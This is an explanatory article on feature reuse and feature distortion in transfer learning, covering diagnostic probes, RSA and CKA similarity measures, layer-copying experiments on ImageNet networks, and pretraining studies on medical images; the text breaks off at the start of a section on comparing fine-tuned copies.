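# Feature reuse and feature distortion in transfer learning, from image networks and BERT to large language models

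## What do feature reuse and feature distortion mean?

In transfer learning, a neural network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. Engineers use it when they have little data for the task they care about and a lot for a related one. A program that reads chest X-rays may start as a classifier of everyday photographs, and a program that sorts customer reviews may start as one trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. The practice is routine, but researchers have found it hard to determine whether the second round of training preserves, damages or replaces what the network learned in the first.

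A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A feature is a quantity that the internal layers compute from the input and that later layers use, such as the presence of a vertical edge in one corner of a picture. During training, gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are.

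### Starting from a trained network

Pretraining is the first, large-scale training of a network, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. To adapt it, an engineer removes the old output layer and attaches a task head, a small new output layer with one output for each possible answer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the resulting predictor as

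f(x) = vᵀ g_B(x)

where g_B(x) is the list of features that layers with weights B compute from the input x, and v holds the weights of the task head. Linear probing keeps B frozen at its pretrained value and trains only v. Fine-tuning starts B at the same value but lets gradient descent change both B and v. Training from scratch also changes both, starting from random weights. Fine-tuning and training from scratch therefore minimise the same loss on the same examples, and any systematic difference between their results has to come from the starting point. That difference can be worth having. Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which pretraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, from 94% to 98%.

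The standard image example starts with a network, usually convolutional, trained on ImageNet, a collection of roughly one million photographs in 1,000 classes. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, so that a filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer often become detectors of edges and stripes at particular angles, and later layers combine their outputs into larger shapes. For chest X-rays, an engineer replaces the 1,000-way output layer with a task head that has, say, five outputs, one for each of five lung and heart conditions, and trains the network further on the scans. Engineers usually do this because medical images are scarce, as *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) notes. ImageNet features do not obviously suit the new task. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg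 and colleagues, 2019) points out that an ImageNet photograph tends to have one clear subject, whereas the signs of pneumonia in an X-ray are local white patches that a doctor has to look for.

The standard example for text is BERT, a language network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). It is a stack of transformer layers, each of which receives a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. The layer's attention heads work in parallel, adding to each word's vector a weighted mixture of information from the other words' vectors. A small network then processes each vector separately. The smaller published version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, and about 110 million weights. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the word pieces in a corpus of about 3.3 billion words and trained the network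 to predict them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence really followed another.

BERT needs only a small task head to classify sentences. Every input begins with a special marker, and the last layer's vector for that marker represents the whole sentence. The task head is a single matrix with one row of 768 weights per label. Classifying reviews as positive or negative therefore takes 1,536 new weights, or about one for every 70,000 pretrained ones. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, pretrained and new, in three passes over the labelled sentences.

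A network's performance depends heavily on the test data. Test data from the same source as the fine-tuning data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). For an X-ray network fine-tuned on one hospital's scans, scans from a second hospital with different machines are OOD. Kumar and colleagues describe a fine-tuned image network that scored 98% on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 82% on STL, a different collection of pictures of similar objects.

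### Rival accounts of the second training

Feature reuse means that a fine-tuned network does well on its new task mostly by using features from pretraining, which fine-tuning has left largely unchanged. In an image network, for example, the edge detectors still detect edges, and the new task head has only learned a useful way to combine what the layers below already compute.

Feature distortion is the more specific claim that fine-tuning changes the pretrained features for inputs like the training data but leaves them mostly unchanged for other inputs. The task head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones, so accuracy on unfamiliar data falls. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a simplified linear network. Distortion presupposes good pretrained features, since there would otherwise be little to damage. A network can also reuse many of its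 pretrained features while distorting them.

In a relearning account, the old features matter much less. Pretraining gives the network a convenient starting point, perhaps with weights of a sensible size, and the network then learns what it needs from the new data much as it would from a random start.

| Account | If one freezes the pretrained layers | Distance from the pretrained weights | Accuracy on unfamiliar data |
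|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Little loss on the new task | Small | Better than training from scratch |
| Distortion | Some loss on familiar data, a gain on unfamiliar data | Possibly modest, but the features shift unevenly between kinds of input | Fine-tuning does worse than linear probing |
| Relearning | Large loss | Large | About the same as training from scratch |

The evidence is usually less clear than these predictions. Raghu and colleagues compared the two starting points on about two hundred thousand photographs of the retina, using a large convolutional network called ResNet-50. Pretraining on ImageNet gave a score of 96.7%, and a random start gave 96.4%, where the score is the probability that the network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The similar scores suggest relearning, but networks with similar scores can have different features. In the researchers' larger networks,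 activations differed more between pretrained and randomly started networks than between two randomly started networks, so the starting weights had an effect that the scores did not show.

How far weights move during training is also an unreliable measure of feature reuse. In the same experiments, the lowest layers of ResNet-50 stayed close to their starting values even when those values were random. Random filters have no learned features to reuse, and Raghu and colleagues attribute the lack of movement to the network being far larger than the task requires. A short distance from the pretrained weights is therefore evidence of reuse only if a network of the same size moves further from a random start.

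Research on large language models has since proposed a reweighting account, in which fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a network uses its existing mechanisms and seldom builds new ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Rosati and colleagues that points toward this account, in which training a model on harmful examples brought back harmful representations already latent in it. Reweighting resembles feature reuse but also covers cases where behaviour changes drastically. For example, a model might stop producing some kind of answer altogether and still contain everything required to produce it. The older work on image networks and BERT is relevant because it examined, in smaller networks, whether features change when outputs do.

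### Diagnostic probes

Task accuracy alone cannot settle these questions, so researchers also examine activations directly. The simplest tool is the diagnostic probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test what information they hold. In the procedure described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), researchers record the activations h of some layer of a trained network for many inputs, then train a separate classifier to predict a known property z from them, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. The network itself stays frozen. A linear probe predicts g(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's weights and g turns the result into a label. This is the same arithmetic as in linear probing, but the purpose is to measure what the activations contain rather than to solve a new task.

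A high probe score means little without a baseline. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) trained probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's activations, and they scored 97.5 out of 100. The same probes still scored about 84 on a BERT with random weights, so most of the score came from the probe and the identity of the words rather than from what BERT had learned.

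Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter check in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on this control task. Belinkov reports that linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. He adds that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to properties of whole sentences.

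Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Activations can carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property.

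Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter erases the property from the activations and checks whether the model performs its task worse. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), the drop in performance should exceed the drop from erasing an equal amount of random information, and restoring the property should restore performance. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues concluded that a property's score in ordinary probing does not correlate with its importance to the task. Belinkov, however, mentions work by Lovering and colleagues in which the ease of extracting a property correlated with predictions that respected it. Still, a probe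 that finds the same information before and after fine-tuning is evidence that the features survived, but only weak evidence that the new task depends on them.

### Comparing activations with RSA and CKA

A probe tests for one property at a time. To measure how much a layer has changed overall, researchers need a score that compares two whole sets of activations. They cannot compare the activations number by number, because the fifth number in one network's vector may have no counterpart in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length.

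Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing relations between inputs. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers can use it to compare a brain region with a computer model, or one species with another (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Merchant and colleagues applied it to BERT before and after fine-tuning. They passed the same text through both versions and picked 5,000 word pieces at random. For each version they filled a 5,000-by-5,000 table with the similarity of every pair of vectors, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. The RSA score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once. If two words lie close together in one version and far apart in the other, the score falls. Merchant and colleagues warn that RSA can pick up differences that don't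 affect what the model does. To reduce that risk, they repeated BERT's pretraining three times and averaged the results.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) follows the same idea. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per feature, holding the activations of one network, and let Y be the corresponding table for the other. Centre both, by subtracting from each column its average. Then

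CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the result of multiplying the two tables of pairwise similarities entry by entry and adding everything up, with similarity now measured by the dot product of two vectors. The denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1.

Take four inputs and two features, and let fine-tuning turn the whole space by a quarter circle, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

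| Input | Features before | Features after |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The columns already average zero. XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(64 + 4) = √68. YᵀY has 2 and 8 on its diagonal, and its norm is also √68. YᵀX contains 8, −2 and two zeros, so the numerator is 64 + 4 = 68. CKA is therefore 68/68 = 1, even though every vector is now at right angles to its old position. A and B are still opposite each other, C and D still lie between them at half the distance from the centre, and CKA depends only on such relations. If fine-tuning had instead doubled the second feature and left the first alone, C and D would have moved outward and CKA would have dropped to 0.86.

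Kornblith and colleagues chose this behaviour because a similarity score should ignore the order and orientation of a network's features, which are arbitrary results of its random start. They wanted the score to respond to other reversible linear changes, such as uneven stretching, because a score that ignored every reversible linear change would give the same answer for all networks with at least as many features as there are test inputs. To test the indexes, they trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture from different random starts and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA matched the correct layers 99.3% of the time. Older indexes based on canonical correlation, the family that Raghu and colleagues used on their medical networks, reached at most 15.1%. On transformers, all of the indexes passed the check.

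CKA can be 1 even when the old task head no longer works. In the worked example, a task head that read the first feature would have received 2 for input A before the rotation and 0 after it. A CKA of 1 means only that a new task head could do as well as the old one did. This matters for feature distortion because, if fine-tuning rotated the features of familiar inputs and left those of unfamiliar inputs alone, CKA would be 1 on each group separately, even though no single task head fitted both.

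CKA can also fall when nothing of consequence has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, split the inputs into two groups and shifted one group a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, they prove, CKA between the original and the shifted activations approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √d

Here ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is that group's average vector in the original, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors, and d estimates how many directions the data really occupy. When the smaller group is a single input among many thousands, ρ is tiny and the limit is usually close to zero. Even in the four-point example, moving D very far away lowers CKA from 1 to 0.16. This happens because dot products grow with vector length, so one distant point dominates the sums.

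Davari and colleagues then tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They shifted the activations of one whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier sorted both the original and shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single image among ten thousand also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was very large. They also trained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers. When they made all the layers look alike under CKA, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point from 85.9%.

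High CKA scores can also mislead. The early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network had high CKA with each other, although their filters looked nothing alike. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, which applies CKA to the language models GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2, treats a low value as definitive evidence that the relations between inputs have fundamentally changed. That conclusion is too strong, because moving a single image can also produce a low value.

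Davari and colleagues note that some of these shifts may not arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together rather than giving up CKA. CKA scores also depend on the number of inputs. In tests on ImageNet pictures, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images. For claims about reuse, the most useful addition to any similarity score is a test of function. After using probes and RSA, Merchant and colleagues froze some of BERT's layers during fine-tuning to find out how many had to change for the model to do well.

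## Which layers of an image network carry over to a new task?

Merchant and colleagues froze some of BERT's layers and retrained the rest, a method that came from image recognition. Researchers there first used it as a practical way to classify pictures. Around 2013, a common approach was to compute hand-designed features, such as summaries of the edge directions in small patches, and train a simple classifier on them. A network trained on ImageNet could replace those features with little effort, provided that its own features were useful for other collections of pictures.

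Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested which layers transfer using a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which each output depends on all the inputs. They trained the network on ImageNet, froze it, ran pictures from other collections through it, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of layer 5, 6 or 7. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, layer 6 gave 86.9% accuracy with 30 training pictures per class, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier system, which combined five hand-designed features. Layer 5 gave at most 77.1%. Frozen features also beat the best earlier result at recognising 397 kinds of scene, with about 41% against 38%, even though ImageNet's labels name objects. In a footnote, the researchers report that the same network with random weights did about as well as traditional hand-designed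 features, so some of the success came from the architecture.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) ran a broader comparison in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, using a network called OverFeat. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the 4,096 activations of the network's first fully connected layer. In a second version, they also added cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures and rescaled the features.

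| Task | Best earlier system without a convolutional network | Frozen features | Frozen features, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Pascal VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes (MIT-67) | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The plain version lost on three of these four tasks, so the abstract's claim of consistently superior results depends on the second version. However, the best rival systems for birds and flowers used extra information, such as the marked positions of a bird's parts or the outline of the flower.

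Razavian and colleagues also trained a classifier on each layer, because they suspected that the deepest layers might be too specific to ImageNet. On Pascal VOC, accuracy rose with depth and stopped rising only at the last two fully connected layers. But these accuracies do not measure how general each layer is. A linear classifier on layer 2 does badly, and would do badly on ImageNet too, because edge features need several more nonlinear steps before they can separate cats from chairs.

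### Copying the first n layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, got around this difficulty by retraining all the layers above the one under test. Networks trained on natural pictures nearly always learn the same kind of first layer, made of colour blobs and edge detectors known as Gabor filters. These features look general, whereas the last layer has one output per class and must be specific to its task. The researchers wanted to know where in between the features become specific, and whether the change is sudden. They defined the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which they can be used for another task B.

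Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two groups of 500, tasks A and B, each with about 645,000 training pictures, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. The network trained on B, called baseB, is the baseline and classified 62.5% of new pictures correctly. For each n from 1 to 7, they then built four more networks for task B. Each starts with n copied layers, and the other 8 − n layers start from random weights and are trained on B.

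| Network | Source of the first n layers | Can those layers change? |
|---|---|---|
| AnB | The network trained on A | No |
| BnB | baseB itself | No |
| AnB⁺ | The network trained on A | Yes |
| BnB⁺ | baseB itself | Yes |

If A3B matches baseB, the first three layers of network A are general, at least for B. If it does worse, there are two possible reasons, and the control network BnB, which receives its own layers back, separates them. Each network took nine and a half days to train on one GPU, so Yosinski and colleagues had only a few runs at each depth.

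| Copied layers | Own layers, frozen (BnB) | Other task's layers, frozen (AnB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Same as baseB | Almost the same as baseB |
| 3 | Somewhat lower | Slightly lower |
| 4–5 | The largest loss | Clearly lower |
| 6 | Nearly back to baseB | Clearly lower |
| 7 | Nearly back to baseB | About 8 points lower, near 54% |

### Two reasons for the loss

One can write the loss from copying another task's layers as a sum:

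acc(baseB) − acc(AnB) = [acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)]

The second bracket is the loss Yosinski and colleagues set out to measure. Both networks have n frozen layers with newly trained layers above them, and they differ only in the task the frozen layers were trained on. The bracket therefore measures specialization, the degree to which features suit task A at the expense of task B.

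Yosinski and colleagues had not expected B4B to perform worse than baseB. B4B keeps the lowest four layers of baseB frozen and trains the upper layers again from random weights. The frozen features are sufficient, since baseB's original upper layers would still give 62.5% accuracy on top of them, but gradient descent fails to find upper weights that are as good. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers adjusted to one another during the original training in ways that the upper layers cannot relearn alone.

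Suppose, for example, that one unit in layer 4 responds to fur and grass together and another to grass alone. Layer 5 can obtain fur by subtracting the second from the first. If an engineer discards layer 5, both units are still useful, but the new layer 5 has to learn that subtraction and many others like it while layer 4 stays fixed. In joint training, layer 4 could have changed too. The BnB⁺ results fit this explanation, because accuracy returns to baseB's level once the copied layers are free to change.

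The loss from co-adaptation peaks in the middle of the network. It may be smaller near the top because gradient descent can easily retrain the one or two layers that remain, or because the upper layers depend less on one another. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

For layers copied from A, broken co-adaptation accounts for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialization accounts for most of it at layers 6 and 7. At n = 7 only the output layer is new, so A7B amounts to linear probing. Almost all of its 8-point loss comes from specialization, since B7B loses hardly anything. Subtracting the BnB loss from the AnB loss to isolate specialization assumes that cutting network A reduces accuracy as much as cutting network B at the same depth. That is reasonable when classes were assigned to the two groups at random.

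Low accuracy after freezing the lower half of a network therefore does not by itself show that its features suit the new task badly, because splitting the network may have reduced the accuracy. The same concern applies whenever someone discards upper layers and keeps lower ones. Researchers later did this when they reset the top layers of BERT before fine-tuning, although the lower layers could still adjust in that case.

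Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) found the same general order in networks that do not process images. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, they trained small networks with four hidden layers to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box, and moved the charge to create a family of related tasks. They compared the layers with a canonical-correlation index. In networks 20 units wide, the first two layers were similar wherever the charge was placed, and the third and fourth depended increasingly on its position. They repeated part of the analysis with the copying protocol of Yosinski and colleagues and got consistent results. The order was less clear in very wide networks, where the second and third layers became more specific and the fourth somewhat more general.

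### Distant tasks and random filters

A random split of ImageNet produces two similar tasks. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, for example, and each half gets six or seven on average. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split, with 551 classes of man-made things on one side and 449 natural ones on the other. They sorted 68 ambiguous classes by hand, counting pizza as man-made and strawberry as natural. Accuracy fell faster with n than it had for similar tasks, and by the final layer it had dropped 25 points instead of 8. They plotted no own-layer controls for this split, so broken co-adaptation could account for some of the drop, though the first experiment suggests very little at that depth.

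Even these two halves are fairly similar, since both consist of ImageNet photographs. An X-ray differs more from either half than the halves differ from each other. Researchers who later studied medical images found that convolutional networks reused features mainly in their lowest layers.

Yosinski and colleagues put random, untrained filters in the first n layers of their network as a lower limit for comparison. Accuracy dropped quickly at n = 1 and n = 2 and was close to guessing from n = 3. Features from a distant task did better than random ones. The network with three random layers failed to train at all, but the researchers note that other settings might have worked, so random filters may be better than this result suggests. In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues had reported that random filters could do almost as well as learned ones in small networks on Caltech-101. Yosinski and colleagues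 suspect that the learned filters in that experiment overfitted the small dataset, which would make the random ones look good by comparison.

Architecture also matters. *Reservoir Transformers* (2020) reports impressive performance from transformers in which some layers are never trained and keep their random starting weights. These layers alternate with trained ones, which can learn to compensate for them, whereas Yosinski and colleagues put all the random layers at the bottom of the network.

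### Copied layers that remain free to change

The most surprising result came from AnB⁺, the networks whose copied layers could keep learning. They did better on task B than baseB, which had trained on B alone from the start, by an average of 1.6 points over all depths and 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. Yosinski and colleagues considered whether longer total training could explain this, since AnB⁺ had a second full round of 450,000 steps. But BnB⁺ had the same second round, and AnB⁺ still beat it by 1.4 points on average.

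People had mainly justified transfer by the scarcity of data for the new task, but task B had 645,000 pictures. In the supplementary experiments, raising the number of pictures per class from 1,000 to 1,300 improved the accuracy of a network trained on all 1,000 classes by only 1.1 points, from 54.1% to 55.2%. That network used a faster training schedule, so the comparison with transfer is rough, but first training on 500 other, broadly similar classes apparently helped about as much as adding a sizeable amount of labelled data.

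The frozen networks test whether features from A are usable for B, but they cannot show whether a network that is free to change would keep those features. For the fine-tuned networks, Yosinski and colleagues report accuracy but do not compare activations before and after the second round of training, so the results do not prove feature reuse. AnB⁺ may have kept its edge and object-part detectors, or it may have replaced most of them and gained only from a good starting point.

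The experiment also could not reveal feature distortion, because all the test pictures for task B came from the same source as its training pictures. The network might have gained 2 points on ImageNet and lost more than that on sketches or blurred photographs, and the published results would have been the same.

### Newer networks and vision transformers

Later researchers returned to the upper layers, which Yosinski and colleagues had found to be specialized. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then tested with linear probes at each layer on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a related dataset. Beyond a certain depth, the activations varied in fewer and fewer independent directions, and accuracy on the unfamiliar classes fell as well. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) restates the hypothesis as a division of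 the network into an extractor, which makes the classes linearly separable, and a "tunnel" above it, which compresses the extractor's output. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, which may help explain why Razavian and colleagues saw accuracy rise almost to the top layer of a network trained on 1,000 classes.

Since then the vision transformer has become a common alternative to the convolutional network. It cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as BERT processes words. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that frozen features from such networks transferred better on average than those of a ResNet-50. *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) found that transformers had an advantage on 13 of 15 tasks, but two of the transformers it tested had to be fine-tuned in full to achieve it.

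Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, trained a linear probe on every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million weights. The last layers gave the best features on datasets close to the pretraining data, but did worse than the middle layers on more distant ones, such as images with added noise. After the researchers fine-tuned the network on each dataset, the last layers again gave the best features. The researchers had no direct measure of distance, so they ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which also depends on how hard the images are to classify.

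A larger study has a similar weakness. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared 15 vision models on 18 collections and calculated how much a probe could gain by reading activations from the best place in the network instead of the final output. The gain was as high as 10 points, and its rank correlation with the difficulty of the collection was 0.87. But difficulty here means the error rate of the probe on the final output, and a probe that already scores 99.6% can hardly improve. Their test on deliberately damaged CIFAR-10 pictures is more convincing. They trained the probe on clean pictures, and the best layer moved lower in the network as the damage grew more severe. Across all the collections, though, the best place was most often an intermediate step inside the last layer rather than its output.

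Probes of this kind keep the network's weights fixed, so, like the classifiers of 2013 and 2014, they do not test what the layers above could do after retraining. For vision transformers, the nearest counterpart to the copying experiment is in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, by Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022). They copied the first n blocks of a network pretrained on ImageNet and filled the remaining blocks with random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained ones. They then fine-tuned the whole network, which corresponds to AnB⁺. The benefit of copying came mostly from the early blocks in vision transformers, but was spread more evenly over the depth of convolutional networks.

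Engineers still have to decide which layers to freeze. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a vision transformer that searches images from the Euclid space telescope for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of objects behind them. The network had first trained on simulated lenses. To preserve what it had learned, the astronomers froze blocks 1 to 8 and retrained blocks 9 to 12 on real data. They chose this split using probes and CKA, both described earlier. Probe accuracy stayed below 80% through block 8 and jumped to 92% at block 9, and CKA showed the largest changes in blocks 10 to 12.

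CKA also showed substantial changes in blocks 1 and 2, which the astronomers set aside because the answer could not yet be recovered from those blocks with a linear probe. That reasoning is weak, since later blocks build on the early ones either way. Freezing the network's own first eight blocks and retraining the rest on the original simulations would have shown how much performance is lost just by splitting the network at that point.

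## How much of the benefit of pretraining comes from reused features?

In the layer-copying experiment of Yosinski and colleagues, networks that started with layers copied from another task and then fine-tuned them beat networks that started from random weights. The scores could not show why. Copied weights provide useful features, but their size also helps training run smoothly, and those in the lower layers suit the usual range of pixel values. Between 2019 and 2022, three groups tried to separate the effect of the features from these other benefits. All three used medical images, which look so little like ImageNet photographs that feature reuse seemed doubtful.

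### Keeping only the scale of the weights

Raghu and colleagues trained networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina, to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, and on 223,000 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. On the retina task, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score only from 96.4% to 96.7%. The researchers also designed small convolutional networks. The smallest, with about one twentieth of ResNet-50's weights, scored 95.8% with or without pretraining.

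On the X-rays, pretraining raised the score for some conditions and lowered it for others. With ResNet-50, the score for edema (fluid in the lungs) rose from 88.3% to 88.9%, and the score for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) fell from 85.5% to 84.4%. Repeated runs often differed by a point or more, so neither change means much. He, Girshick and Dollár had reported a year earlier that pretraining does not necessarily improve the final result, even when the two tasks are similar.

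Pretraining helped more when there were fewer images. To find out how much of that help came from features, Raghu and colleagues tested a third initialization. For each layer, they computed the mean and variance of the pretrained weights, then drew new weights at random from a normal distribution with those values. This keeps the scale of the pretrained weights but removes learned features such as edge detectors.

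| Retina images for training | Random start | Scale only | Pretrained | Share of the gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | – | 94.6% | – |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 73% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% | None |

The last column shows the fraction of the total gain that comes from scale. At 50,000 images, scale accounts for 0.2 of the 0.4 points gained, but these numbers are too small to support a firm percentage. The result at 10,000 images is more informative, and there only about a quarter of the gain is left for features.

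The scale-only start also made ResNet-50 learn much faster than an ordinary random start. One reason is that gradient descent sends an error signal from the output back through the layers, and each layer's weights multiply it. If each of 50 layers enlarged the signal by a tenth, it would grow more than a hundredfold. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, measured the signal in ResNet-50. It grew quickly as it passed back through randomly started layers and stayed stable in pretrained ones. They attribute the stability mostly to pretrained weights being small in the directions where the signal is strongest. That property depends on how the weights are arranged, so copying their mean and variance cannot reproduce it.

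Raghu and colleagues found that shuffling the pretrained weights, which keeps their exact distribution, trained the network no faster than keeping only their scale. They concluded that any further speedup would have to come from correlations between weights. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels gave its first-layer weights correlations that matched those in the image data. On CIFAR-10, drawing fresh weights with suitable correlations for three convolutional layers worked as well as copying those layers from the network trained on random labels. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) draws random filters for a new network using the correlations found in one that had ordinary pretraining. These filters carry some of the structure that pretraining produced, so the line between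 weight statistics and features is not sharp.

Raghu and colleagues also copied only the lowest n layers of ResNet-50 and started the rest at random. Copying the first layer reduced the number of training steps needed to reach a score of 91% more than any later addition did, although each later addition was a whole block of layers. The network learned just as quickly when they replaced the pretrained filters in the first layer with edge and stripe detectors generated from a formula. In another variant, they kept the pretrained weights for the lower half of the network, halved the width of the upper half, and started the upper half at random. This matched full transfer in both speed and score.

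The pretrained features were still usable. When the researchers froze the lower layers, ImageNet features did much better than random ones on the retina task and somewhat better on the X-rays. Useful features can therefore add little to the final score if the network can learn equally good ones from the new data, as it apparently could with 250,000 images.

Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining mainly helped large networks when images were scarce. A later study, *CheXtransfer* (2021), compares many published architectures on CheXpert and reports larger gains for smaller networks, with an average gain of 1.5 points. MobileNetV2, designed for phones, gained 4.0 points, while the much larger InceptionV4 lost 0.2. The small networks in the two studies had different designs, so the benefit may not depend on the number of weights.

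### Removing the shapes from the pictures

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) changed the new task's pictures instead of the weights. They used chest X-rays from CheXpert and the photographs, clip art and quick line drawings from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 kinds of object in different styles. For each of the four sets, they trained one ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights and another from random weights, using 50,000 training pictures. On clip art, the pretrained network reached 74.3% accuracy and the randomly initialized one 57.9%. Pretraining helped most on photographs, as feature reuse would predict, but it also helped somewhat on drawings and X-rays.

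They then cut every picture into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks leave parts of objects recognisable, but single-pixel blocks destroy every shape and leave only the picture's set of colours, which Neyshabur and colleagues call its low-level statistics. In the most extreme version, they also moved the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately.

Accuracy fell for both networks as the blocks shrank. On photographs and clip art, the pretrained network's advantage as a fraction of its own accuracy shrank too. This is good evidence that much of the advantage came from features that respond to shapes. On line drawings the advantage did not shrink steadily, so something else in the pretrained weights must have helped there.

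Training speed, which Neyshabur and colleagues measured as the average accuracy on the training pictures over 100 passes through the data, behaved differently. The pretrained network learned at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, whereas the randomly started one slowed drastically as the blocks shrank. They conclude that the speed advantage is independent of feature reuse and credit the low-level statistics of the data. But the pretrained weights keep their scale when the pictures are shuffled, and Raghu and colleagues had found that scale alone could speed up training. Training a network with random weights of the pretrained scale on the shuffled pictures would have distinguished the two explanations.

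In a second experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues saved the ImageNet network at many points during pretraining and fine-tuned each saved version. The advantage in training speed stopped growing after about 10 passes through ImageNet. The advantage in final accuracy kept growing until about the 60th pass on photographs and clip art, but only until about the 10th on line drawings. A network apparently acquires whatever speeds up later training early, but takes much longer to acquire the features that raise accuracy on pictures similar to ImageNet's. Liu and colleagues found that longer pretraining can even hurt, since transfer in their experiments improved at first and later became worse.

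### Comparing two fine-tuned copies

If fine-tuning keeps the pretrained features, two copies of one pretrained network should still resemble each other after separate fine-tuning runs. Neyshabur and colleagues compared such pairs with pairs of networks trained from scratch.

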